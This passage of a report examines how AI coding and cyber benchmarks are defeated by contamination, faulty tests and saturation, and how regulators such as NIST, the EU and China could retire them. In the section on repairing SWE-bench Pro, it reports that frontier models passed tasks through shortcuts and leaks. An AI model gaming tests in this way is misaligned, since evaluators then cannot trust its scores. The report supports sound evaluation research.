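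They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, so they rejected others that worked. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the problem description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the hardest quarter of the benchmark and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, but it is already well above Brand and Denain's upper estimate of 10%. The two reviews disagreed even about the hard problems. Brand and Denain tried to be strict, but they rejected only 35% of the ones they examined.

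OpenAI also tested three models for contamination: one of its own, one from Anthropic and one from Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for at least some of the problems. This shows that all three were trained on part of the benchmark, but not how much of it.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave a larger estimate in September. Human experts gave each model a few fragments of a bug report, without the code, and checked whether it produced details they had not yet shown it. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the problems. On more than 18%, a model could recall the fix or the tests. The second figure seems more important, because remembering the answer gives a model a much larger advantage than remembering what the bug report was about. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, which separates the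 chance of contamination from proof of it, likewise found that models were widely exposed but confirmed incidents were fewer.

Unfair tests understate a model's ability and contamination overstates it, but OpenAI found evidence that the two errors interact, so they may not simply cancel out. A model that saw a problem in training is more likely to know the unstated details that an unfair test requires. Near the top of the scale, where most of the unsolved problems were faulty, a higher score may therefore reflect little more than better recall of the training data.

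On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and recommended that other developers do the same. This was 18 months after it published the benchmark and 16 months after the first outside criticism.

### The scores that kept coming

Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified scores after OpenAI stopped. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from the companies' own documents lists scores of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, but "NA" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's decision therefore made the benchmark less useful for comparing companies, though Anthropic could still use it to compare its own models.

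The June scores are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which described the 82 faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A model that failed all 82 but solved every other problem would score 83.6%. To reach 95.5%, Claude Mythos 5 must have passed about 60 of the 82. It may have remembered the details that the tests required, or it may have been good enough to guess them from each project's conventions. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too quick to call a problem impossible. We can't tell which explanation is right from the score alone, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

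Anthropic had tried to address the problem, however. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another coding benchmark, Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening SWE-bench Verified and two related tests for problems the model seemed to have memorised, and excluding them from the headline scores. (If Anthropic did the same in June, the sum above is only approximate.) Excluding these problems is clearly better than reporting the raw score. But each developer then decides which problems count for its own model, so two companies could report scores on different sets of problems under the same name.

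Epoch AI took a middle course, labelling the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* but still hosting the results and quoting its estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate. On 12 February, 11 days before OpenAI's announcement, it had finished a major upgrade of its system for running the benchmark, and it was still making small improvements in March. The label is the closest parallel in this case to NIST's restriction of DES to legacy systems, since it warns new users without taking anything away from existing ones.

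### A replacement that lasted 135 days

OpenAI told developers to report SWE-bench Pro results until better tests were ready. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, had released SWE-bench Pro as a harder test of the same kind, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI conceded that it was not perfect. It had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, added the test to its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explained that developers were already moving to it from SWE-bench Verified.

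The first objection came the next day in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In many of them, the tests barely checked the feature the task asked for, so an incomplete solution could pass. In one, the tests accepted only a wrong solution. A commenter later reported auditing the full set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter had told the maintainers and received no reply.

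A forum post that relies on an AI model's judgment is weak evidence, but other evidence soon supported the same conclusion. In May the company Datacurve had an AI judge check ten model configurations' solutions to 30 random tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the grading in SWE-bench Pro accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. Datacurve's figures for its own test, DeepSWE, were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, so the size of the difference deserves some suspicion.

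In mid-June Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents because models could game it, and used DeepSWE instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. The OpenAI agent had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. One defective benchmark had changed the order of the two companies' agents, and a buyer who looked only at the overall index could not have known.

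OpenAI then audited the test it had recommended and published the result in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a post by the software vendor Hyrax, gives the publication date as 8 July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a panel of five engineers for each task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and wrote that "we retract our earlier recommendation". It named no replacement, but asked others to build new tests, with experienced developers writing the tasks from scratch.

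OpenAI's first notice had come 16 months after outsiders began to criticise SWE-bench Verified, but its notice on SWE-bench Pro took less than five months. One reason is that auditing had become easier, as OpenAI notes that AI models can now inspect tasks, tests and attempted solutions at a scale that was recently impractical. Scores had also risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so faulty tasks soon made up a large share of the unsolved ones. And SWE-bench Pro was another company's test, so OpenAI had less of its own work to defend.

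This mattered for safety as well as sales, because OpenAI uses such scores to help decide whether and how to release a model. If a test wrongly fails correct solutions, the developer may underestimate what its model can do, which is worse than overestimating it when the capability is dangerous.

### Repairing the successor

In October 2026 Scale AI published a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro instead of withdrawing the benchmark or defending it as it stood. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the repairs in detail. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the suspect tasks. When a task's instructions left out something the tests required, an engineer added it, and a second engineer who had never seen the task then had to solve it from the new text alone. When the tests were at fault, the engineers usually dropped the task. They repaired 391 tasks, removed 89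 and kept 642.

Altogether they changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%, more than twice the 30% that OpenAI estimated were broken. But the two figures measure different things. In 223 of the repaired tasks, only the grading files changed, and another 15 repairs fixed no defect. OpenAI's estimate is probably the better guide to how many tasks gave misleading results.

The engineers also closed off ways of gaming the test. A frontier model had used a shortcut on 351 of the tasks it passed. With the shortcut removed, it still passed 237 of them, so about a third of those passes had depended on the shortcut.

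On the repaired test, the best system scored 99.4%. Some of the rise from July's 80.3% must come from newer models, but the old score clearly overstated how much models still had to learn. Dan and colleagues argue that a test so near its ceiling is still useful because it separates weaker systems, the lowest of which scored 87.2%. They have a point, since the repaired test scores about 0.47 on the saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues use. That is only moderate saturation, because the fifth-best system is almost four points behind the best. There is also a set of 51 hard tasks for the strongest models, but the leader has already solved all but one.

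Repairing a benchmark can also make its scores ambiguous. At about the same time, another team published SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which refined 102 tasks and left fewer opportunities to cheat. When that team blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. A "SWE-bench Pro" score could now come from the original, Scale AI's new version or the other team's version, and the three are not comparable. NIST avoided this problem with DES by giving the stronger cipher a different name.

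### Networks built to be broken into

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, are the best example of an official evaluator reporting the defeat of its own tests. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In early 2026, AISI published results for seven models on this range and a second one, Cooling Tower, and none of the models finished either range.

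In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI announced this result together with a warning that ranges without defences would stop being hard enough to tell the most capable models apart, and said that it planned to build hardened and defended ones. No model had yet completed Cooling Tower when AISI gave this warning, but a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in May.

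By then AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks was also becoming too easy to be a reliable measure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses these tasks to estimate the length of the jobs a model can do on its own, measured by the time a human expert would take. The estimate only works if the model fails some of the tasks. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more.

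AISI kept the collection usable by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate the estimate. The limit is a sensible way to keep old and new results comparable, and AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. The figure could mislead if quoted without that caveat, because a model with a budget forty times larger, which AISI allows on its ranges, may be able to do much more.

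The Last Ones was still used after it was defeated. In July, AISI used it to compare freely downloadable models with the strongest closed ones. That was reasonable because the downloadable models were several months behind and the range could still measure how far they got.

AISI meanwhile built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI had planted weaknesses in earlier ranges for models to find, but Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted way in.

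On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its Zero Energy cyber range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

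The result has important limits, most of which AISI listed itself. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards were switched off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and unusually simple, without the cloud services and old equipment that most real companies have. Even so, the result is much stronger evidence than the earlier ranges could give. GPT-6 Astra had not succeeded against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, but it broke into AISI's hardened network every time. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking.

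Success rates on Zero Energy still separate GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that beat it, from GPT-5.6 Sol, but no longer separate them from each other. The two still differ in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures help judge what an attacker could afford, so a range can still provide useful information after every strong model has beaten it, though it can't show how much further the strongest model could have gone.

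### Safety tests without a clear end

The defeat of the best-known safety benchmarks is harder to date. TruthfulQA came out in 2021, and in 2024 Ren and colleagues showed that scores on it closely follow models' general ability. A benchmark with this fault can keep ranking models indefinitely, so a developer could truthfully report that it still separates models while misleading buyers about what it measures.

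The table below covers only tests with dated evidence of defeat, so it omits three other well-known tests from 2024: HarmBench, which measures refusals; WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons; and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Their absence doesn't show that they still work or that their maintainers have said nothing.

### After the notice

Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove the copies people already have. For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan reviewed nearly a thousand papers that cite three collections of images of people, and found that researchers kept using collections after their creators had retracted them. Because the creators retracted them over ethical concerns such as privacy, one might have expected researchers to give them up more readily than a coding test that was merely out of date.

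SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern so far. In March 2026, a month after OpenAI's notice, *Cross-Context Verification* called it the "de facto standard" for judging how well models write code. In September, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* still described it as a central benchmark for coding agents. Its successor, SWE-bench Pro, has followed a similar pattern. Three months after OpenAI's retraction, Dan and colleagues wrote that model releases and leaderboards widely reported its scores.

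Some of this later use is harmless. Both papers on SWE-bench Verified study contamination, and a benchmark known to be contaminated is good material for that, so counting every paper that uses a defeated benchmark would exaggerate the problem. The problem arises when a developer or buyer treats the score as a measure of ability, as in the June table of Anthropic's models. San Joaquin and colleagues predicted this kind of inertia in 2025, reasoning that no regulation requires anyone to check whether a benchmark is still valid.

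The delay in the table is the time from the first published evidence against a test to the maintainer's first public warning. "Not checked" means that we did not look for a warning, and the maintainer may well have issued one.

| Test | Published | First evidence against it | Maintainer's first warning | What the maintainer did | Latest use found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | October 2024 | February 2026 (16 months) | Stopped reporting scores | Anthropic, June 2026 |
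| SWE-bench Pro | 2025 | February 2026 | October 2026 (8 months) | Published a repaired version | Model releases, October 2026 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Not checked | May 2026 | May 2026 (no delay) | Kept them, with a limit on tokens | AISI, May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Early 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 (no delay) | Built harder ranges | AISI, July 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Early 2026 | May 2026 | April 2026 (a month early) | Built harder ranges | AISI, May 2026 |
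| Zero Energy | December 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 (no delay) | Too early to say | AISI, December 2026 |
| TruthfulQA | 2021 | 2024 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

No maintainer whose actions are known has withdrawn its test, so the table has no column for withdrawal. OpenAI came closest by ending its own use of SWE-bench Verified, but anyone can still run the problems.

The 16-month delay for SWE-benchVerified is correct only if we count from *SWE-Bench+*, to which Brand and Denain had a serious reply. If we count only evidence that nobody seriously disputed, we start from OpenAI's own audit and there is no delay. That seems too generous to OpenAI, since most of the contamination problem was foreseeable from the day it built a test out of public code.

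AISI's delays of zero also call for caution, because only AISI can run its ranges. The public learns of a defeat when AISI chooses to publish it, so the evidence and the warning carry the same date. An evaluator that kept a defeat quiet would also show a delay of zero, for as long as nobody else could run the test. For Zero Energy, the real interval was short. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin, and published less than three weeks later.

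## Do official AI evaluation standards endorse particular tests, and can they withdraw them?

Most official documents on AI evaluation explain how to choose and run a test but leave the choice to the evaluator, so they have no endorsement of a particular benchmark to withdraw. The clearest exception is a US government benchmark for hacking ability, which is classified. EU and Chinese rules have more force than NIST's advice, but they also mostly describe the kind of test a developer should run.

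None of the AI documents below has everything that FIPS 46 had: one named algorithm, binding force, a five-yearly review, a promise to reassess after any breakthrough, and a way to be cancelled.

### Advice on choosing a benchmark

The closest thing the US has to a general standard for AI benchmarks is AI 800-2, a draft NIST released on 30 January 2026. It is voluntary guidance for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI models, and covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results.

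NIST does not seem to have finished AI 800-2. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still linking to the draft. In early December NIST listed no final version among its AI centre's updates, but this is weak evidence because the list doesn't show the draft either. NIST has also set no date for a later review. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST promises only to update its guidelines as the field advances. That is about as vague as its 1999 promise to review DES "as appropriate".

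The draft does cover contamination, in its part on selecting benchmarks, according to NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The network's own document, which builds on the draft, covers saturation as well as contamination. It advises evaluators to check for saturation, read some of the questions, and consider contamination, which can be reduced by keeping questions or answers private. An evaluator who finds a benchmark saturated can pick another one. But the network has no list of approved tests to remove it from, and the next evaluator has to discover the problem again.

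Some of the network's advice may favour old benchmarks. It suggests checking whether others have reported results on a benchmark, because those results help to validate and interpret new results. It also suggests comparing scores with those the developer published, in case the evaluator is running a degraded copy of the model. Both suggestions are sensible, but they are easier to follow with a famous benchmark than with a new one, an advantage DES also had over its successors.

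Software may have a similar effect. The network mentions two testing toolkits, Inspect from the UK's AISI and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, that come with many public benchmarks installed. A newcomer could easily mistake a benchmark's inclusion for formal approval. A warning label inside the toolkit would probably reach more evaluators than a new paragraph of guidance.

The network's document doesn't cover most safety benchmarks. It deals mainly with what models can do, and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave and of their safeguards, including automated refusal tests. Anyone checking whether HarmBench still works would have to adapt advice written for other kinds of test. The document also isn't independent support for NIST's approach. NIST says its AI centre hosted the network's talks on the subject in December 2025, and that the preliminary consensus reflected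 many of the centre's own efforts.

### What the commenters wanted

NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so we know only about those the commenters posted themselves. It was more open about DES, when it summarised the comments in its notices.

The Princeton University researchers wanted NIST to treat reliability as a goal alongside accuracy. They had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. Suppose two models each complete 70% of their tasks. One fails the same 30% every time, which a user can plan around, while the other fails a different 30% on each run. A single run would give both the same score. The researchers also found that errors in a benchmark's answer key distort reliability measures more than accuracy measures, because a model that is confidently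 right but marked wrong looks overconfident.

The other letter came from 18 civil rights and civil society groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA). They asked for tests of discrimination and for new benchmarks in areas such as housing and lending. NFHA had tested how language models recommend homes, using another AI model as the judge. It reported that the test would break if the developer retired the judge model, a risk DES never faced. A benchmark can therefore stop working even though its questions are still sound and nobody has decided to withdraw it.

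Both letters propose additions to NIST's guidance, and neither asks how to retire a benchmark. This is understandable, since the guidance is voluntary and nobody has to use a bad benchmark. But that may change. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small organisation, warns that evaluation results are increasingly used in credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. An insurer that set premiums by a benchmark score would have a reason to defend the benchmark even if NIST had doubts about it.

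### Statistics and do-it-yourself tests

NIST names benchmarks in AI 800-3 only to illustrate statistical methods. According to its *New Report* of February 2026, NIST analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond and two other common benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well the model would do on all questions of the same kind.

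The distinction between generalized and benchmark accuracy affects whether a benchmark counts as saturated. Suppose two models score 95% and 93% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. For generalized accuracy, the questions are a sample, and the standard error of the gap is about 2.4 percentage points if we count all 198 questions and treat the scores as independent. The two-point gap is smaller than that, so we can't tell from the benchmark which model is better at such questions in general. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and the only noise comes from variation between runs, so the same gap could be clear with enough runs. A maintainer following NIST's report could therefore judge the benchmark saturated or not, depending on which kind of accuracy they care about.

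AI 200-2, a draft from August 2026, avoids endorsing tests in a different way, by having organisations develop their own. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for developing these assessments, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". If a hospital builds its own test and the test stops working, the damage is limited to that hospital, but outsiders are unlikely to notice. A faulty shared benchmark misleads everyone who uses it, but many more people are looking for its faults. Outsiders were the first to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

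NIST has been consistent about this. In an undated draft on AI measurement, it said that it did not believe a single meaningful metric for all of AI was possible and that it could not cover every application itself. NIST (2025) planned a testing standard as an overarching framework to help people design their own tests. In January 2026, NIST published a report that sketches how to judge whether an AI standard achieves its goals, such as reducing harm and promoting innovation. Such a method could eventually support a review of these documents, but it has no schedule.

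### A test that NIST runs itself

NIST came closer to endorsing particular tests in July 2026, when it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data it keeps secret to reduce the risk of contamination, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*. Researchers can also contribute datasets, and NIST will run leading models on them in return. The first three tasks, according to NIST, involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so none of them tests whether an AI model is itself dangerous.

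PYMNTS reports that NIST cautions that publishing a result does not mean the government approves of or endorses a product. This disclaimer is about the models, but NIST surely gives the tests some endorsement by running and scoring them. NIST would also have to be the one to retire a test.

If NIST publishes its comparisons, outsiders could notice some failures, such as top scores bunching together, which Akhtar and colleagues warn that keeping a test secret does not prevent. But outsiders could not check the answers or find out whether a contributor's data had leaked. The public would depend on NIST to report those faults, just as it depends on AISI for news of the cyber ranges.

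NIST (2026) calls its road map for the programme "Version 1.0", which suggests that NIST expects to revise it. The four phases that PYMNTS describes all expand the programme, with more datasets, applications and models. New tasks would make each old one matter less, which may be a reasonable substitute for formal withdrawal as long as nobody quotes the old scores on their own.

### A classified benchmark with an official threshold

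An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 attaches an official consequence to a benchmark, which none of NIST's documents do. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) had 60 days to "develop and maintain" a classified process for benchmarking the hacking abilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

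The NSA's director decides which models qualify. NIST's director has a consulting role in designing the process but is not on the list of officials to consult about that decision. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final say to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body like NIST.

The consequence is mild for now. The order also sets up a voluntary framework for developers, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause that bars using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

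Outsiders know little else about the framework. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that when the White House finished the framework in August, an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that the framework was still not public in September.

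There is a good case for secrecy, since classified questions are unlikely to end up in training data and publishing a detailed test of hacking ability might help attackers. But secrecy also means outsiders cannot tell whether the benchmark still works. The newest models may already beat it as easily as they beat AISI's hardest cyber range. If so, nearly every new model would cross the threshold, and the label would no longer single out the dangerous ones. The duty to "maintain" the process suggests that somebody should then fix the benchmark, but the public could not check whether anyone had.

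Users who distrusted the NSA's advice on DES could study the algorithm and judge it for themselves, which is impossible with a classified benchmark.

### The office that would have to act

Withdrawing a standard requires people with the time to notice a failure and the independence to announce it. In the US, this job would fall mainly, for unclassified tests, to NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows an executive order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, as NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks as helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified tests of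 dangerous capabilities.

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, though others think it could bring the centre more money and prominence.

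The same report says that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST published the centre's draft on uplift testing 16 days after the report came out. Unlike a draft on method, though, an announcement that a government test has failed might embarrass someone.

The centre's procurement work, though one of its smaller projects, could matter more than its guidance. NIST says the centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to support AI evaluation during federal procurement. If agencies could buy only models that passed a named benchmark, suppliers would build and budget around that benchmark, and replacing it would cost them money. There is no sign that the agreement includes such a requirement.

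### European law

The EU's AI Act is binding and refers to benchmarks, but does not name any. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which officials are to judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to have such capabilities. As technology develops, the Commission can change this threshold and supplement the benchmarks through legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission could therefore use this process to make a benchmark official, and would presumably have to use it again to replace one.

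Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This wording could partly serve the purpose of DES's breakthrough clause. A developer that relied on a publicly defeated test would struggle to call it state of the art, even if nobody had formally withdrawn it. But someone has to argue that each defeated test is no longer state of the art, and a developer can dispute that.

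The code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers a way to show that they comply. The network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the same result). The code prescribes no particular benchmark, but each company that signs it must write a safety framework and reassess it every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think it has become inadequate.

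Like the original DES review clause, that rule combines a fixed date with a trigger, though its interval is one year instead of five. But the company reviews its own framework, and it could find the framework adequate without asking whether each test in it still works. The arrangement for revising the code as a whole is looser, since under the Act the EU's AI Office encourages revision only "as appropriate".

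Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to models and their developers, and the Commission has no equivalent power to take a discredited benchmark out of use.

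Harmonised standards would be the nearest European equivalent to a FIPS. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a standard, the Commission can maintain, restrict or withdraw its legal status. NIST restricted DES and later withdrew it.

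The AI standards mostly concern high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, and the EU has postponed the related duties. If one of these standards requires a specific benchmark, companies will build their compliance work around it and are likely to resist replacing it, as some users of DES did in 2004. The legal presumption would give them a stronger reason to keep a defeated benchmark than any NIST guidance does.

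### Pass marks in China and grades from industry

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is formally a recommendation. It grew out of a February 2024 technical document that had more force in practice than a recommendation, because services used it for the safety assessment they needed before a public launch. Under the 2024 document, each provider builds its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them about political content. The model must then give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample.

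The 2024 document also recommended that providers update the question bank at least once a month, which is far more specific than any rule on refreshing questions in the American or European provisions. Monthly updates should help against contamination, but they do less about a test that is too easy. The provider writes the questions and the pass mark stays at 90%, so every provider could keep passing with new questions even after the results had stopped being informative to a regulator.

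Industry has its own official-looking tests. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include large technology companies, launched AILuminate in December 2024. It grades chatbots on how they respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, and MLCommons keeps about half of the roughly 24,000 prompts private. Unlike most academic benchmarks, AILuminate has a standing organisation that can issue new versions and stop supporting old ones without government approval. MLCommons may still find it difficult to withdraw a version, because a good grade has commercial value and some of the companies that would lose one are members.

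### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

A developer's safety framework can also endorse a test, because the developer uses the result to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its risk levels, such as "Critical" for hacking, in words. OpenAI chooses which tests to use as evidence and can drop one without asking anyone. It dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

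Defining the levels in words has an advantage over naming a benchmark, because the threshold still applies when a test fails. But the developer then needs new evidence of which side of the threshold its model is on, and until it has some, it can interpret the old results in its own favor.

A company can withdraw a test faster than a government can, but it can also drop one because a new model did badly on it. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether that is the reason unless the company explains its decision, as OpenAI did with its audit. The US government has not solved this problem. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor them.

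### Where a delay like that of DES could arise

| Document or test | Force | Names particular tests? | Review or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES (FIPS 46), for comparison | Binding on federal agencies | Yes, one algorithm | Five-yearly review, reassessment after a breakthrough, formal withdrawal |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary | No official list | Updates promised, no date |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Voluntary | Three, as illustrations | None announced |
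| NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | Voluntary | No, users build their own | None announced |
| AITE | Voluntary | Yes, NIST's own | Growth in four phases |
| US classified benchmark | Sets an official label, participation voluntary | Presumably, in secret | Officials must "maintain" it |
| International network's document | Voluntary | No | None announced |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | No | Companies reassess their frameworks every 12 months or sooner |
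| EU harmonised standards | Presumption of compliance | Could in future | Objection, then restriction or withdrawal |
| Chinese standard | Recommended, with regulatory weight | No, providers write the questions | Monthly refresh recommended in 2024 |
| AILuminate | Voluntary | Yes, its own | MLCommons decides |
| Company frameworks | Set by the company | The company chooses | The company decides |

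A lag like that of DES requires an official approval that people depend on and that someone can withdraw. The classified American benchmark already has an official approval that people depend on. If the benchmark fails, the government could keep using it for years, and the delay would not appear in the public record. A visible lag is most likely with European harmonised standards, because they have legal force and a formal procedure for withdrawing it, but one of them would first have to name a benchmark. AITE could develop the same problem if buyers begin to treat its scores as a qualification.

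The endorsement lag doesn't apply to the rest of NIST's guidance or to the network's document, because they never approved a benchmark. Revising AI 800-2, for example, would not change the status of SWE-bench Verified. NIST therefore doesn't have to defend a broken test, but no official body is responsible for announcing that a popular one is broken.

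## How well does the DES record predict the fate of defeated AI tests?

The history of DES is a good guide to what users will do with a defeated AI test, which is mostly to keep using it, but a poorer guide to what maintainers will do. Of five predictions drawn from it, one has held up well, one is mostly wrong, and the AI cases are too few or too mixed to settle the other three. Nobody made these predictions in advance, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

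| Prediction from DES | What happened with AI tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction comes before withdrawal | OpenAI went straight from endorsing two coding tests to rejecting them | Mostly wrong |
| Withdrawal waits for a successor | OpenAI named a successor in February 2026 but none in July | Right once, wrong once |
| The lag grows with the installed base | The most widely used test had the longest lag, among very few cases | Not yet testable |
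| A cheap public demonstration moves a maintainer whom calculations had not moved | Maintainers acted on demonstrations, but mostly their own | Partly right |
| Use outlasts withdrawal | Evaluators scored new models on SWE-bench Verified for at least six months after OpenAI's notice | Right so far |

### Restriction before withdrawal

NIST restricted single DES to legacy systems more than five years before it withdrew the standard, and it took the same intermediate step with SHA-1 and Triple DES. No maintainer is known to have withdrawn an AI test completely, so the nearest equivalent is an organisation ending its own support for one.

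OpenAI has twice withdrawn its endorsement of a benchmark, with no intermediate step either time. In February 2026 it wrote that SWE-bench Verified was no longer suitable for "frontier launches at today's performance levels" and recommended that other developers stop reporting the scores. The stated reason could have supported a restriction instead, with developers keeping the test only for weaker models. In July OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in a single post.

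AISI came closer to the DES pattern when it kept its first cyber range to compare weaker, freely downloadable models. But AISI was deciding how to use its own test, and nobody else had to follow its choice.

NIST restricted DES instead of withdrawing it outright because agencies owned equipment that ran it and could not replace it all at once. An AI evaluator has to test each new model from scratch, so there is no old equipment to exempt. The useful distinction for a benchmark is between strong and weak models, and a maintainer would have to redraw that line every few months.

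### Waiting for a successor

When NIST restricted DES in 1999, it presented Triple DES as protection for agencies until AES was ready. It withdrew single DES only after publishing specifications for both Triple DES and AES.

OpenAI's first notice fits this pattern well. In it, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a stopgap. The company had already been reporting results on that test for some months, so it gave up very little. At least one other developer followed. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, about a new coding model, says the company chose SWE-bench Pro on OpenAI's recommendation.

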